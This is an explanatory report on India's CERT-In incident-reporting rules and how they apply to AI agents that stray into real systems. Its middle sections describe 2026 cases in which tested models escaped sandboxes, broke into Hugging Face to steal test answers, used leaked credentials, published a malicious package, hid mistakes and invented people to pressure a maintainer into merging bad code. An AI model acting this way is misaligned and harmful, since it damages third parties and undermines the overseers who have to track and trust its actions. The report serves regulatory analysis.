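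India may find it hard to stay noncommittal. It is campaigning for a Security Council seat in 2028–29 and has made AI one of its priorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UNSC Election 2028-29* (2026). Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, before that term would begin.

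## When an AI agent's action must be reported as a cyber incident

The ministry's sources were right that "an obligation to report exists", at least when an AI agent gets into records it has no permission to see. A company that notices this must tell CERT-In within six hours, and deliberately keeping quiet is a crime. But the obligation depends on whether computers or data were compromised, so harm done by an AI system is not enough by itself to require a report.

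### From the Act to the list of incidents

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 provides for a national agency to deal with cyber incidents, and the government appointed CERT-In to the role in October 2009. Subsection (6) lets CERT-In demand information from and give directions to companies, data centres "and any other person". Subsection (7) makes it an offence to refuse. The section does not itself require anyone to report an incident.

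The duty to report first appeared in rules the government made under the section. The Government of India's *Information Technology (The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team …) Rules, 2013* (2014) let anyone affected by a cyber security incident report it, and made reporting compulsory for listed types. Organisations had to report these "as early as possible to leave scope for action", but the rules set no deadline in hours.

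CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, issued on 28 April 2022, list 20 types of incident that organisations must report within six hours. The law firm Alston & Bird concluded that the Directions effectively amend the 2013 Rules. The Directions also made not reporting much riskier, because section 70B(7) punishes anyone who disobeys a direction. Before 2022, a company that broke only the reporting rule would probably have faced the Act's residual penalty, then at most 25,000 rupees.

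Two of the 20 entries matter most for AI. The third is "Unauthorised access of IT systems/data". The twentieth is "Attacks or malicious/suspicious activities affecting" systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

The twentieth entry seems to be meant for cases where the AI system is the victim. In answers to common questions published in May 2022, CERT-In explained it as covering attacks on machine-learning models, for example with deceptive data that makes a model malfunction. An agent that reads forbidden files fits the third entry much better. The sources' interpretation therefore works best with that entry, which doesn't mention AI and would also cover an employee who read the same files.

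### Cyber incidents and AI incidents

The 2013 Rules define a cyber incident as a real or suspected adverse event that causes, or is likely to cause, an offence or harm to critical services by impairing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of electronic systems or information. The definition also covers events that threaten public safety, undermine public confidence or hurt the economy.

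A "cyber security incident" is narrower than a "cyber incident". It is an adverse event that violates an "explicitly or implicitly applicable security policy" and results in unauthorised access or use, disruption of a service, or unauthorised changes to data. The 2022 Directions use both terms for the same list of reportable incidents.

Neither definition requires a human attacker or a bad intention, so nobody has to decide whether an agent meant harm or can have intentions at all. The Rules mention acts "by a person as well as an entity" only when defining a third term, "cyber security breaches". The lack of either requirement is the best legal support for the sources' claim that cyber incidents "include an incident of this nature".

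An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not anyone's computer security is breached. The cyber rules have no such category. If an agent copies a customer database without permission, that is both an AI incident and a cyber incident. If a gang locks a hospital's records using ordinary software, that is only a cyber incident. A recruitment model that unfairly rejects women causes an AI incident, but there is nothing to report to CERT-In because the model has read only the applications it was supposed to.

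The definition's words about public safety make this distinction less clear. Its clumsy grammar allows them to be read on their own, in which case almost any dangerous AI product could cause a "cyber incident". This makes little difference in practice, because the Directions require reports only of incidents on the list.

### Who reports, when and how

The duty applies to service providers, intermediaries (such as social networks and internet providers), data centres, companies and government organisations. Sole traders and professional partnerships count as companies for this purpose, but private individuals are exempt. CERT-In says the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever", including foreign firms that serve Indian customers.

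More than one organisation may have to report the same event. One of the published questions is about whether a contractor or its client should report an attack on the contractor's servers that exposes the client's data. CERT-In answered that any entity that notices the incident must report it, that a contract can't transfer this duty, and that a confidentiality clause is no excuse for not reporting.

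The six hours start when the organisation notices the incident or someone brings it to its notice. If an agent copies salary files at 2 a.m. on Sunday and an administrator finds out at 10 a.m. on Monday, the report is due by 4 p.m. on Monday. The deadline is less clear if monitoring software sent an alert on Sunday that nobody read, because the Directions do not say whether an unread alert counts as bringing the incident to the organisation's notice.

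The company can report by email, telephone or fax. The Directions leave the contents of the report to a form on CERT-In's website. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the first notification must include the nature of the incident, when the organisation detected it, which systems or data were affected and what the organisation immediately did to limit the damage. The list does not include whether an AI agent was involved, which model it used or what instructions it had. A company could truthfully report unauthorised access to its payroll without mentioning that its own agent was responsible, at least until CERT-In asked.

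CERT-In then gives the report a tracking number, analyses it and advises on containment. Under the 2013 Rules it generally can't identify the victim or the reporting organisation without written consent or a court order, except in matters such as national security. It can publish general trends, but the public may never hear about a particular incident, even if the company reported it properly.

Organisations must also keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days and submit them along with the report. CERT-In's examples include firewall, database and remote-login logs, and it wants records of both failed and successful attempts. If an agent used a valid password, such logs might record only that a permitted account opened a file. To find out why, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of the steps it took. CERT-In's examples include neither, but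 it says the list is not exhaustive, and "all" systems presumably includes the software that runs the agent.

The Directions require organisations to keep the logs in India. CERT-In's answers first allow storage abroad if the organisation can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but then say that providers serving Indian users need to keep them in India. An Indian company that rents a foreign AI agent would be wise to keep a copy of the logs in India.

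### The penalty, and what has changed since 2022

Anyone who disobeys the Directions can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees (10 million rupees, or about $110,000), or both. The maximum fine was one lakh rupees (100,000) until 30 November 2023, when an amending Act raised it. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) shows the old and new wording side by side. The amending Act abolished prison terms for several other offences under the Information Technology Act but kept this one. CERT-In's answers predate the change and give the old fine.

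Every three years, the 2023 Act also raises the fines it covers by a tenth of the minimum, so the first increase fell due at the end of November 2026. Section 70B(7) sets no minimum fine, so its fine does not increase. Parliament passed a much larger amending Act in 2026, but the list of amended laws in TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not include the Information Technology Act.

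Before a prosecution, a CERT-In officer reports the failure to the agency's director general, a review committee chaired by the ministry's top civil servant considers the case, and the director general then authorises an officer to file a complaint in court. CERT-In has said it will use the power "reasonably" and when non-compliance is deliberate. A company that reports honestly after eight hours therefore probably faces little risk of prosecution, and much less than one that decides to hide an incident.

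The six-hour rule was still unchanged in 2026. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that CERT-In restated it in an AI cybersecurity blueprint published in May. When the sources said "As it is, an obligation to report exists", they were most likely referring to the April 2022 text.

### Too broad and too fast?

Lawyers and companies objected to the rule as soon as it came out. Their main complaint was that it was ambiguous, as in BloombergQuint's *New Rules For Reporting Cybersecurity Breaches Ambiguous, Say Experts*. Alston & Bird called the Directions "broadly worded", and a question that CERT-In chose to answer describes some of the listed types as "very broad". Taken literally, the entry on phishing covers every fraudulent email that reaches a company's staff.

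Six hours is also very little time to understand an incident. A bank that finds strange database queries at noon must report them by six in the evening. By then it may not know whether they came from a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent following a badly written instruction.

CERT-In addressed the complaint about speed by saying that an organisation can send whatever it knows within six hours and add the rest within a reasonable time. An incomplete early report can still help CERT-In warn other possible victims, which is the main reason for a short deadline.

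Its answer to the complaint about breadth was weaker. It said the six-hour limit applies to a listed incident that also meets one of these criteria:

- It is severe and affects public information infrastructure.
- It is a data breach or a data leak.
- It is large-scale or of a very frequent kind, such as intrusion into computers or websites.
- It affects human safety.

These criteria closely resemble the priorities that the 2013 Rules set for assigning CERT-In's own staff. They are sensible, but the Directions contain no such test. CERT-In warns that its answers are "not a legal document" and do not change the Act or the Rules, so a company that relied on them would be trusting the agency not to enforce the Directions as written. The answers also give no deadline for a listed incident that meets none of the criteria. Presumably the company must still report it "as early as possible".

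A cautious lawyer would tell a client to report everything on the list within six hours. If many clients follow that advice, CERT-In will receive a lot of trivial reports along with the serious ones.

### Duties to other regulators

If the incident is also a breach of personal data, rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act will require the company to report it to the Data Protection Board of India within 72 hours. This duty starts on 13 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory Update Notification of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, although Chambers lists it among current duties. In mid-November 2026 the board had no chairperson or members to receive a report, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

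The new duty will cover loss of access to personal data as well as theft, so it should apply to an agent that deletes customer files by mistake. Penalties can reach 250 crore rupees, according to Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026), compared with a maximum fine of 1 crore rupees for disobeying CERT-In.

Financial firms already have a second six-hour deadline. Under directions the central bank issued on 31 July 2026, they must report cyber incidents on its online platform, DAKSH, within six hours of detection and also notify CERT-In, according to KPMG's *RBI's technology focused master directions issued on 31 July 2026* (2026). Commercial banks, payments banks and non-bank lenders each have their own version of the directions, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31,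 2026* (2026).

The version for credit information companies, which keep people's borrowing records, defines a cyber incident as one that harms the security of an information asset "whether resulting from malicious activity or not" (Reserve Bank of India (2026)). This wording suits AI agents better than anything in CERT-In's list because it expressly includes accidents. Under the securities regulator's own reporting system, incidents on CERT-In's list must be reported within six hours and others within 24 hours. Operators of officially designated critical systems, such as parts of the power grid, must also report incidents within six hours to the agency that protects critical infrastructure.

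### Five cases

| Case | Is it on CERT-In's list? | Who must report it to CERT-In? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a firm's records without permission | Yes, as unauthorised access | The firm, and any other organisation that notices |
| Attackers corrupt a firm's own AI model | Yes, under the AI entry | The firm, and the model's supplier if it notices |
| A deepfake of a director tricks a company into paying a criminal | Probably, as spoofing | The company |
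| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | No | Nobody |
| An agent misbehaves in a sealed laboratory test | No | Nobody |

In the first case, an agent's access can be unauthorised even if it has a valid password, as agents often do. Suppose a company gives its agent a password for repairing the website, and the password also opens the payroll. If the agent opens the payroll, the fact that the password worked is a weak argument that the access was authorised. CERT-In mentions "poor security controls" as one way in which unauthorised access happens, and a security policy can apply implicitly, just as an employee with a master key has no permission to read colleagues' medical files.

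The argument is stronger if the company told the agent to look at anything it needed, because then the agent may not have broken any policy and there may be no incident to report. Unfortunately, this means a company that sets careful limits for its agents will have more to report than one that sets none.

Many agents also run on a model in another country, so whatever the agent reads goes to the model developer's computers. CERT-In counts even an accidental release of confidential data to an "untrusted environment" as a data leak. Whether the developer's computers are untrusted probably depends on the contract. If they are untrusted, the payroll incident is also a data leak, and the six-hour limit applies even on CERT-In's lenient reading.

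If the agent belongs to someone else, its operator must also report the intrusion once it notices. The Act can apply to a foreign operator when the computer is in India, although enforcing it against a company with no Indian office would be difficult. A private researcher who discovers the intrusion may report it but doesn't have to.

CERT-In wrote the twentieth entry for attacks on a firm's own model. If criminals feed a bank's fraud detector false examples until it approves their transactions, the bank must report the attack. It is harder to say how minor an attack can be and still require a report. People constantly try to talk public chatbots into breaking their rules, and each attempt is arguably a "suspicious" activity. Most do not meaningfully "affect" the system, and CERT-In's criteria would exclude nearly all the rest from the six-hour limit. A firm that finds a weakness in its model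 that nobody has exploited has no duty to report it, because CERT-In treats reporting a vulnerability on its own as voluntary.

In a deepfake fraud, a criminal might imitate a finance director on a video call and persuade a clerk to transfer money. The company should report this, even though no one breaks into a computer and so it isn't a cyber security incident in the narrow sense. The list includes "Identity Theft, spoofing and phishing attacks", and CERT-In describes spoofing as one person or program posing as another by falsifying data to gain an illegitimate advantage. Fraud is also an offence, which brings the event within the wider definition of a cyber incident.

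A pensioner defrauded in a call at home has no duty to report it, but the platform that carried the call might have a duty if it noticed the fraud. Chambers says the 2026 changes to the rules for online platforms also require them to report certain offences to the appropriate authorities.

In the medical case, a patient asks a chatbot about a dose and takes the amount it recommends, which is far too high. This is a serious AI incident, but the software did what its operator allowed it to do, with data it was allowed to use. The Act defines cyber security as protecting computers and information from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction (Gazette of India's *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2008)), and bad advice is none of these. CERT-In's criterion about human safety does not make the incident reportable, because it applies only to incidents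 already on the list. The incident would be reportable if someone had tampered with the model or its medical data, since it would then be an attack on an AI system.

The laboratory test is the case closest to the concerns of the researchers who wanted to slow AI. Suppose an agent in a closed environment steals a password from an imaginary company and lies about it. The laboratory set up the environment to see what the agent would do, so the agent has accessed nothing without authorisation. The "suspected" events covered by the Rules are events that may already have happened, not ones that might happen after the model's release. The agent's tendency to steal passwords is more like a vulnerability, which the laboratory may choose to report.

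OpenAI's agent escaped from its training sandbox in September, but India's reporting rules would have applied only if the incident had involved a computer in India. If a tenant of the planned Hyderabad campus had a similar accident, it would have to report it within six hours of noticing that the agent had reached a real system without permission, even if that system was the tenant's own.

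## AI agents that entered Indian systems

Some of the tests that AI developers ran in 2026 turned out not to be sealed off from outside systems. On 15 October CERT-In warned that agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. None of those organisations noticed, so although the six-hour reporting rule applied to them, the six hours could not start until someone told them what had happened.

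### The cases behind the journalist's question

When asked about "recent cases", the ministry's sources said that the reporting rules already covered straying agents, according to PTI's report in Business Standard. Two days later, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) linked the Indian debate to an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and to six episodes that OpenAI had disclosed that month. In those episodes, models concealed mistakes, acquired credentials without permission and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had also reported straying agents over the summer. The journalist who asked the question probably meant some or all of these cases.

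The Hugging Face intrusion began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and had given them no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside the test environment, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the attack, which the company announced the week before OpenAI identified the models as its own.

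That report prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. It found six in which Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

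That explanation fits some of the models' actions better than others. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, continued its attack after stating in its reasoning that the target was real, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

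Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI's test in July was different because the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

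Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, or about one in five of the 43 runs in which AISI used the model. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters against misuse, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, and one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

It is also unclear whether the model believed its victims were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in a simulated re-creation of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic considers the July behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire,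 2026). None of this matters much for India's reporting rules, because an event can be a cyber incident without bad intent.

### What CERT-In found in India

CERT-In published advisory CIAD-2026-0049 late on 15 October, 24 days after the ministry's briefing, and rated it "critical". The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) described it as India's first official account of such break-ins. As a warning, the advisory imposes no new duties. But it does show that CERT-In, which receives the incident reports, interprets the rules as the ministry's sources did, at least for agents that enter other people's systems. CERT-In refers to "cyber incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent".

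The advisory covers two different kinds of incidents. In the first, agents that AI developers were testing went beyond their assigned tasks and reached Indian systems. In the second, criminals deliberately used agents to attack Indian targets. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that both kinds exploited old, well-known security gaps.

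Developers told CERT-In several times that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through cloud accounts with excessive permissions and by using credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. Agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credential, so an organisation that removes an intruder also has to replace the leaked credential to prevent others from using it.

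CERT-In does not name the developers or the organisations, and it gives no number beyond "multiple". OpenAI had similarly reported in its July updates that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other companies' services, in some cases only to read. Nothing published connects those accounts with India. CERT-In gives no dates for the disclosures, so it is unclear whether the ministry's sources already knew of Indian cases when they said in September that "the issue is coming up with frontier models".

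CERT-In found criminals' AI agents through its own searches for intruders and its forensic work on suspicious activity. Attackers seeking money had used publicly available AI tools for security testing against Indian organisations. Several agents worked in parallel for hours or days, which helped the attackers cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage from days to a few hours. If victims had not cleaned up their systems completely, the attackers returned within days and on a larger scale.

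This second group has little to do with the calls to slow frontier AI, because the tools are already in circulation and a halt to training in California would not remove them. Developers run the tests, however, to find out what new and more powerful models can do, so a pause in developing such models would reduce the need for these tests.

### Ordinary weaknesses and the vendors' advice

CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses "conventional", and its findings imply conventional remedies. Organisations should keep passwords out of code and configuration files that outsiders can read, replace any that have leaked, give each cloud account only the permissions it needs, and clean up thoroughly after an intrusion. They can do all of this without knowing whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

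An intruder with a valid password is harder to notice. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard (*Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, 2026) that leaked credentials and unnecessary permissions let an agent reach information without setting off any alarm. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security company, said that businesses buying AI-powered defences should ask for concrete evidence that the product can detect the misuse of a valid credential.

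Sunil Sharma of Sophos, which sells security products, recommended that organisations treat each AI agent as a separate identity with as few permissions as possible, monitor it continuously and keep logs. Atul Arya of Blackstraw, a technology services company, said a human should stay involved in anything consequential or irreversible that an agent does. Both recommendations make sense for a company's own agents, but the agents in the disclosed cases belonged to someone else, so the victims could hardly have given them identities or put a human in charge of them. Sharma's advice to isolate testing from live systems is more relevant, although the developers needed it most.

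(The same article reports that "most" of the targeted companies had no idea of the breach. CERT-In's own text is starker. In the cases that developers disclosed, no affected organisation detected the access.)

### Why a shorter deadline for the victim would hardly help

The sources had promised to tighten the "norms, timeframe and content" of reporting. Tightening the timeframe is least likely to help with stray test agents, at least if it means the time the victim has to report. For example, an agent being tested abroad might find a leaked password and read the customer records of a transport company in Nagpur.

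| When (invented) | What happens | Hours since entry |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 10:00 | The agent enters the company's system | 0 |
| Day 20, 10:00 | The developer's review finds the intrusion | 480 |
| Day 25, 10:00 | The developer tells the company | 600 |
| Day 25, 16:00 | The company's report to CERT-In is due | 606 |

If the government cut the limit from six hours to one, CERT-In would receive the company's report after 601 hours instead of 606, less than 1 per cent sooner. The report would probably also be worse, because at 10:00 on day 25 the company knows only what the developer has told it, and in an hour it could do little more than forward the message. CERT-In could have had the report five days earlier if the developer had told the company on the day it found the intrusion, and up to 25 days earlier if the developer had watched the test as it ran.

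The delays in the example are realistic. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and the company found all three on 24 July, so the earliest went unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time from the start of the activity to discovery |
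|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim's security team, with OpenAI also finding unusual activity internally | Not published |
| AISI's test | AISI's security team | About 3 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | At least 85 days for the earliest |
| Disclosed Indian cases | The developers, in internal reviews | Not published |

Hugging Face is the exception, which suggests that victims can sometimes detect such agents. However, the agents that attacked it did so conspicuously, compromising the company's platform to get the answers they were seeking. An agent that logs in with a working password and only reads data is much harder to distinguish from an employee.

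A shorter reporting deadline makes more sense for attacks by the criminals' agents. If attackers need only a few hours from entry to final damage, a report in the sixth hour may come too late for the first victim, and an earlier report could help CERT-In warn the next one. But a shorter deadline helps only if the first victim notices the attack, and CERT-In found at least some of these intrusions before the victims did.

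The company in Nagpur can check its own logs once the developer has told it about the intrusion. But only the developer's transcript would contain each command the agent gave and perhaps its stated reasons, so the developer would hold the best evidence, quite possibly in another country.

### Whether the law already bound the developer

CERT-In calls the developers' disclosures "voluntary". If the law did not require them, the developers could have said nothing, and the Indian organisations might never have found out.

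But the 2022 Directions don't confine the duty to a company's own computers, and by CERT-In's account they cover foreign companies with Indian customers, including the largest American developers. On this reading, the developer in the example had to report to CERT-In by 16:00 on day 20, five days before the company in Nagpur did.

The duty to report probably did bind developers with Indian customers, although no court has decided the point. The Directions were supposed to be broader than the 2013 Rules, and it would be odd to excuse the company that caused an intrusion while threatening its victim with prosecution. A developer could argue, with some force, that the reporting system is meant for victims. The Rules invite reports from those "affected" by an incident, and the published answer requiring everyone who notices an incident to report it concerned a contractor and its client, both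 of whom had a stake in the servers. A foreign laboratory whose agent entered a system is a less obvious case.

CERT-In's use of the word "voluntary" doesn't settle it either, since the word may mean only that the developers came forward before anyone asked them. The agency may also have been avoiding a confrontation with the only people who could tell it about these intrusions. A developer that discloses an intrusion admits that its agent entered someone's computer without permission, and the Information Technology Act allows the owner to claim compensation for that. The prospect of prosecution for reporting late would give the developer another reason to keep quiet.

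Even developers acting in good faith could miss the six-hour deadline. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. It has not named them, and there is no indication that any was Indian. If one had been, the deadline would have passed before Monday. Six hours may also be too short for a developer to establish which country a system is in and whether the agent gained access to it.

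The rule would be even harder to apply to a test by a foreign government. If the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had been an Indian working alone, that person would have had no duty to report, because the Directions exempt private individuals. India could in theory have demanded a report from AISI, but it would have had little prospect of prosecuting a British government institute for failing to send one.

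Even if the Directions bind developers, they don't require a developer to search its old tests for intrusions, and one that never looked would have had nothing to report. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found one affected run in every 23,501.

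## What tighter reporting would change, and what has changed

Ministry sources promised to tighten the "norms, timeframe and content" of incident reporting, and said in September that the government was already doing so. By 6 December 2026, CERT-In had published several new documents about AI and cyberattacks. But as far as the public record shows, it had not amended the 2022 Directions, so the duty that carries a possible prison sentence had not changed since the briefing.

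The content of reports is easier to change than the norms or the deadline, because the Directions refer organisations to a form on CERT-In's website, which the agency can update "from time to time". Changing either of the others would take a new direction or law.

### Norms: who reports, and what counts

Any organisation that notices one of 20 listed types of incident must report it, but the list doesn't mention AI agents as intruders. CERT-In could add an entry for unauthorised access by an AI agent, whatever the agent's operator intended. This would add little work for firms, since the existing entry on unauthorised access probably covers such cases. The main benefit would be to weaken the argument that an agent with a working password had permission to use it.

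An entry that covered agents going beyond their intended tasks, as the journalist's question in September did, would be far too broad. Agents stray in trivial ways, for example by opening the wrong file in a folder they are allowed to use. If a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in a thousand strayed like this, it would send CERT-In 3,650 trivial reports a year. A better entry would apply only when an agent reaches data or systems whose owner had not given it access.

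CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million cyber incidents in 2025, or about 2,000 every six hours, according to the Press Information Bureau. Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) gives a lower official figure of about 2.4 million, up from 1.15 million in 2023. Neither figure separates incidents that companies reported from those CERT-In found through its own monitoring, but whatever the split, the agency might learn more from fewer reports.

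One way to get fewer would be to make the agency's informal test of seriousness binding. In CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, the agency limits the six-hour deadline to data breaches, severe attacks on public infrastructure and a few other categories. If CERT-In put this test into the Directions, firms would save on trivial reports and on legal advice about them. But the agency would sometimes miss a small incident that was the first sign of a large one. (Online intermediaries have the opposite problem. According to the same answers, they must also report types of incident that are not on the list, depending on their nature, severity and impact.)

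For stray test agents, the most useful change would be an explicit duty on the developer to tell both CERT-In and the organisation whose system its agent entered. The Directions probably bind many developers already, but they do not require anyone to warn the affected organisation. Most of the extra work would fall to developers, who would have to identify the organisation and find someone there to contact. If a developer couldn't reach the right person, CERT-In could pass on the message, because the Directions require every organisation they cover to give it a contact person's name, email address and mobile number.

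Such a duty would work better if developers had to review any test in which an agent might have reached the internet. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs shows that a large review is possible, though a small Indian laboratory would find it harder to afford one.

CERT-In could also require reports of weaknesses that nobody has exploited, including an agent's tendency to steal passwords in a sealed test. CERT-In says in its published answers that reporting a vulnerability on its own is not mandatory "at present", which allows for a later change. But developers find such tendencies all the time, and requiring them to report each one would create a lot of work for them and give CERT-In thousands of documents that need no immediate action.

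CERT-In probably can't add harm without a security breach to its reporting rules by itself, because its power to issue directions serves its cyber security functions. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras proposes an independent ombudsman for AI incidents, since no agency does for them what CERT-In does for cyber incidents. That would place no burden on CERT-In, but firms would have to report to one more body.

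### Timeframe: the deadline, and what starts it

An organisation has six hours to report an incident after noticing it or hearing about it. Before April 2022, it only had to report "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*. India has already shortened the deadline so much that another cut would gain little.

A shorter limit might even reward inattention. With a one-hour deadline, a company that watched its systems all night would have to write reports at 3 a.m., while one that didn't check until morning could write them then. In its published answers on incidents that stay hidden for a long time, CERT-In only repeats that the six hours run from noticing and reminds organisations to use appropriate security controls. A company that takes a year to notice an intruder therefore still meets the deadline if it reports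 within six hours of noticing.

The government could instead count the reporting time from when a competent organisation would have noticed the incident, for example when its monitoring software raises an alert. Somebody would then have to read the alerts day and night. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk continuously takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A large bank already has such a desk, but a start-up with 30 employees would have to hire a security company. CERT-In would also have to argue with firms about when they should have noticed. The change would do little about an agent that logs in with a valid password, because the login may raise no alert.

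Reporting in stages would take less work. India's telecom operators already do this. Under rules that took effect in November 2024, they must describe the incident and the affected system within six hours (Agrawal, 2024, *Report cybersecurity cases within 6 hrs*). Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, they must also say how many users it affected, for how long and where, and what they have done about it. CERT-In's own answers let other organisations complete a report within a "reasonable time", which is hard to enforce. A fixed second deadline would mean one more form for the firm, but CERT-In would not have to chase it for the details.

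A deadline for developers to warn victims would save the most time. In the invented case of the Nagpur transport company, a 24-hour limit would let the company report to CERT-In four days earlier. But a hurried developer could warn the wrong organisation and reveal the victim's weakness to it.

### Content: what the report has to include

In its first report, an organisation must describe the incident, the affected systems and the immediate response, but it doesn't have to disclose whether an AI agent was involved. Once CERT-In knows about a case, the Directions let it order the organisation to supply much more information in a set format by a set time, even in "near real-time". Failing to comply counts as disobeying the Directions. CERT-In could therefore demand the name of the model or a transcript of the agent's actions without changing any rule.

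It is hard to know when to ask about an AI agent's involvement. The form could ask every firm whether an AI agent took part, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. This would take a firm a minute and let CERT-In count these cases. Further questions could ask who operated the agent, which model it used, what its instructions were and how it got in. The victim often won't know, so it would make sense to require those answers only from the agent's operator.

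Transcripts are the most valuable evidence, but they also take the most work to prepare and interpret. An agent may take thousands of steps in one run, and its transcript can contain trade secrets or personal data copied from the victim. The developer would have to remove what CERT-In didn't need, and CERT-In would have to employ people who could interpret the rest. A summary in the first report, with the full transcript kept for inspection, would probably be enough in most cases.

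An investigator comparing a transcript with the victim's logs also needs the times in both to be correct. If the developer's clock is ten minutes slow, the agent's command to open a database may have an earlier time in the transcript than its login has in the victim's logs. The 2022 Directions already require organisations to synchronise their clocks with official time servers.

### What CERT-In published

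On 26 April 2026, well before the briefing, CERT-In issued an advisory on AI-driven attacks called *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* explains that organisations should be able to handle several attacks at once and report incidents promptly and with enough substance, and that they should choose their technical, legal and regulatory contacts in advance. The firm says the advisory lacks the statutory force of the 2022 Directions, but CERT-In has previously asked organisations to show that they were following relevant advisories.

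The blueprint of 25 May is longer and more practical. It recommends that organisations patch or contain a flaw within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already using it against systems connected to the internet, according to JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026). For organisations that use AI agents, CERT-In (2026) recommends limiting what each agent may do, monitoring it continuously, logging its actions and having a way to shut it down in an emergency. These are sensible precautions against agents that act outside their instructions. However, the blueprint only repeats the six-hour rule on reporting, and both JSA and Khaitan & Co regard it as guidance, not law.

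The guidelines for technology vendors came out on 10 June. In CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), the agency asks companies that supply software, hardware or cloud services to India to do several things that go beyond the 2022 Directions:

- Tell affected organisations and CERT-In immediately about any serious vulnerability in a product in use, whether or not anyone has exploited it.
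- Send affected Indian organisations a preliminary notice of an incident "at the earliest possible stage", with a copy to CERT-In.
- Follow up with the root cause, the forensic findings and the preventive measures as soon as is reasonably practicable.
- Keep Indian customers and CERT-In regularly informed until recovery is complete if the case involves customer data, exposed credentials or an AI-assisted attack.

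The vendor guidelines also set faster targets for fixing flaws that attackers could probably exploit with AI. For ordinary office systems, a vendor should fix a critical flaw of this kind in an emergency release, compared with 5 days for one reported through the usual channels. For a flaw in the next category down, the target is 7 days instead of 15.

On 30 July, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told Parliament about guidelines that ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026) describes as "requiring" all vendors to take such measures. That word is too strong, because CERT-In wrote nearly all of the guidelines with "should" or "are advised to", called them "guidelines / recommendations" and attached no penalty. Only the six-hour rule, which CERT-In repeated from the Directions, is a legal requirement.

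The notice to affected organisations is close to what the company in Nagpur needed. But the incident provisions concern "deployed products or services", so they don't cover an agent that a developer is still testing. The company also might not be the developer's customer. CERT-In could cover this case by extending its wording to any organisation whose systems a vendor's AI enters, and then issuing the extended wording as a direction.

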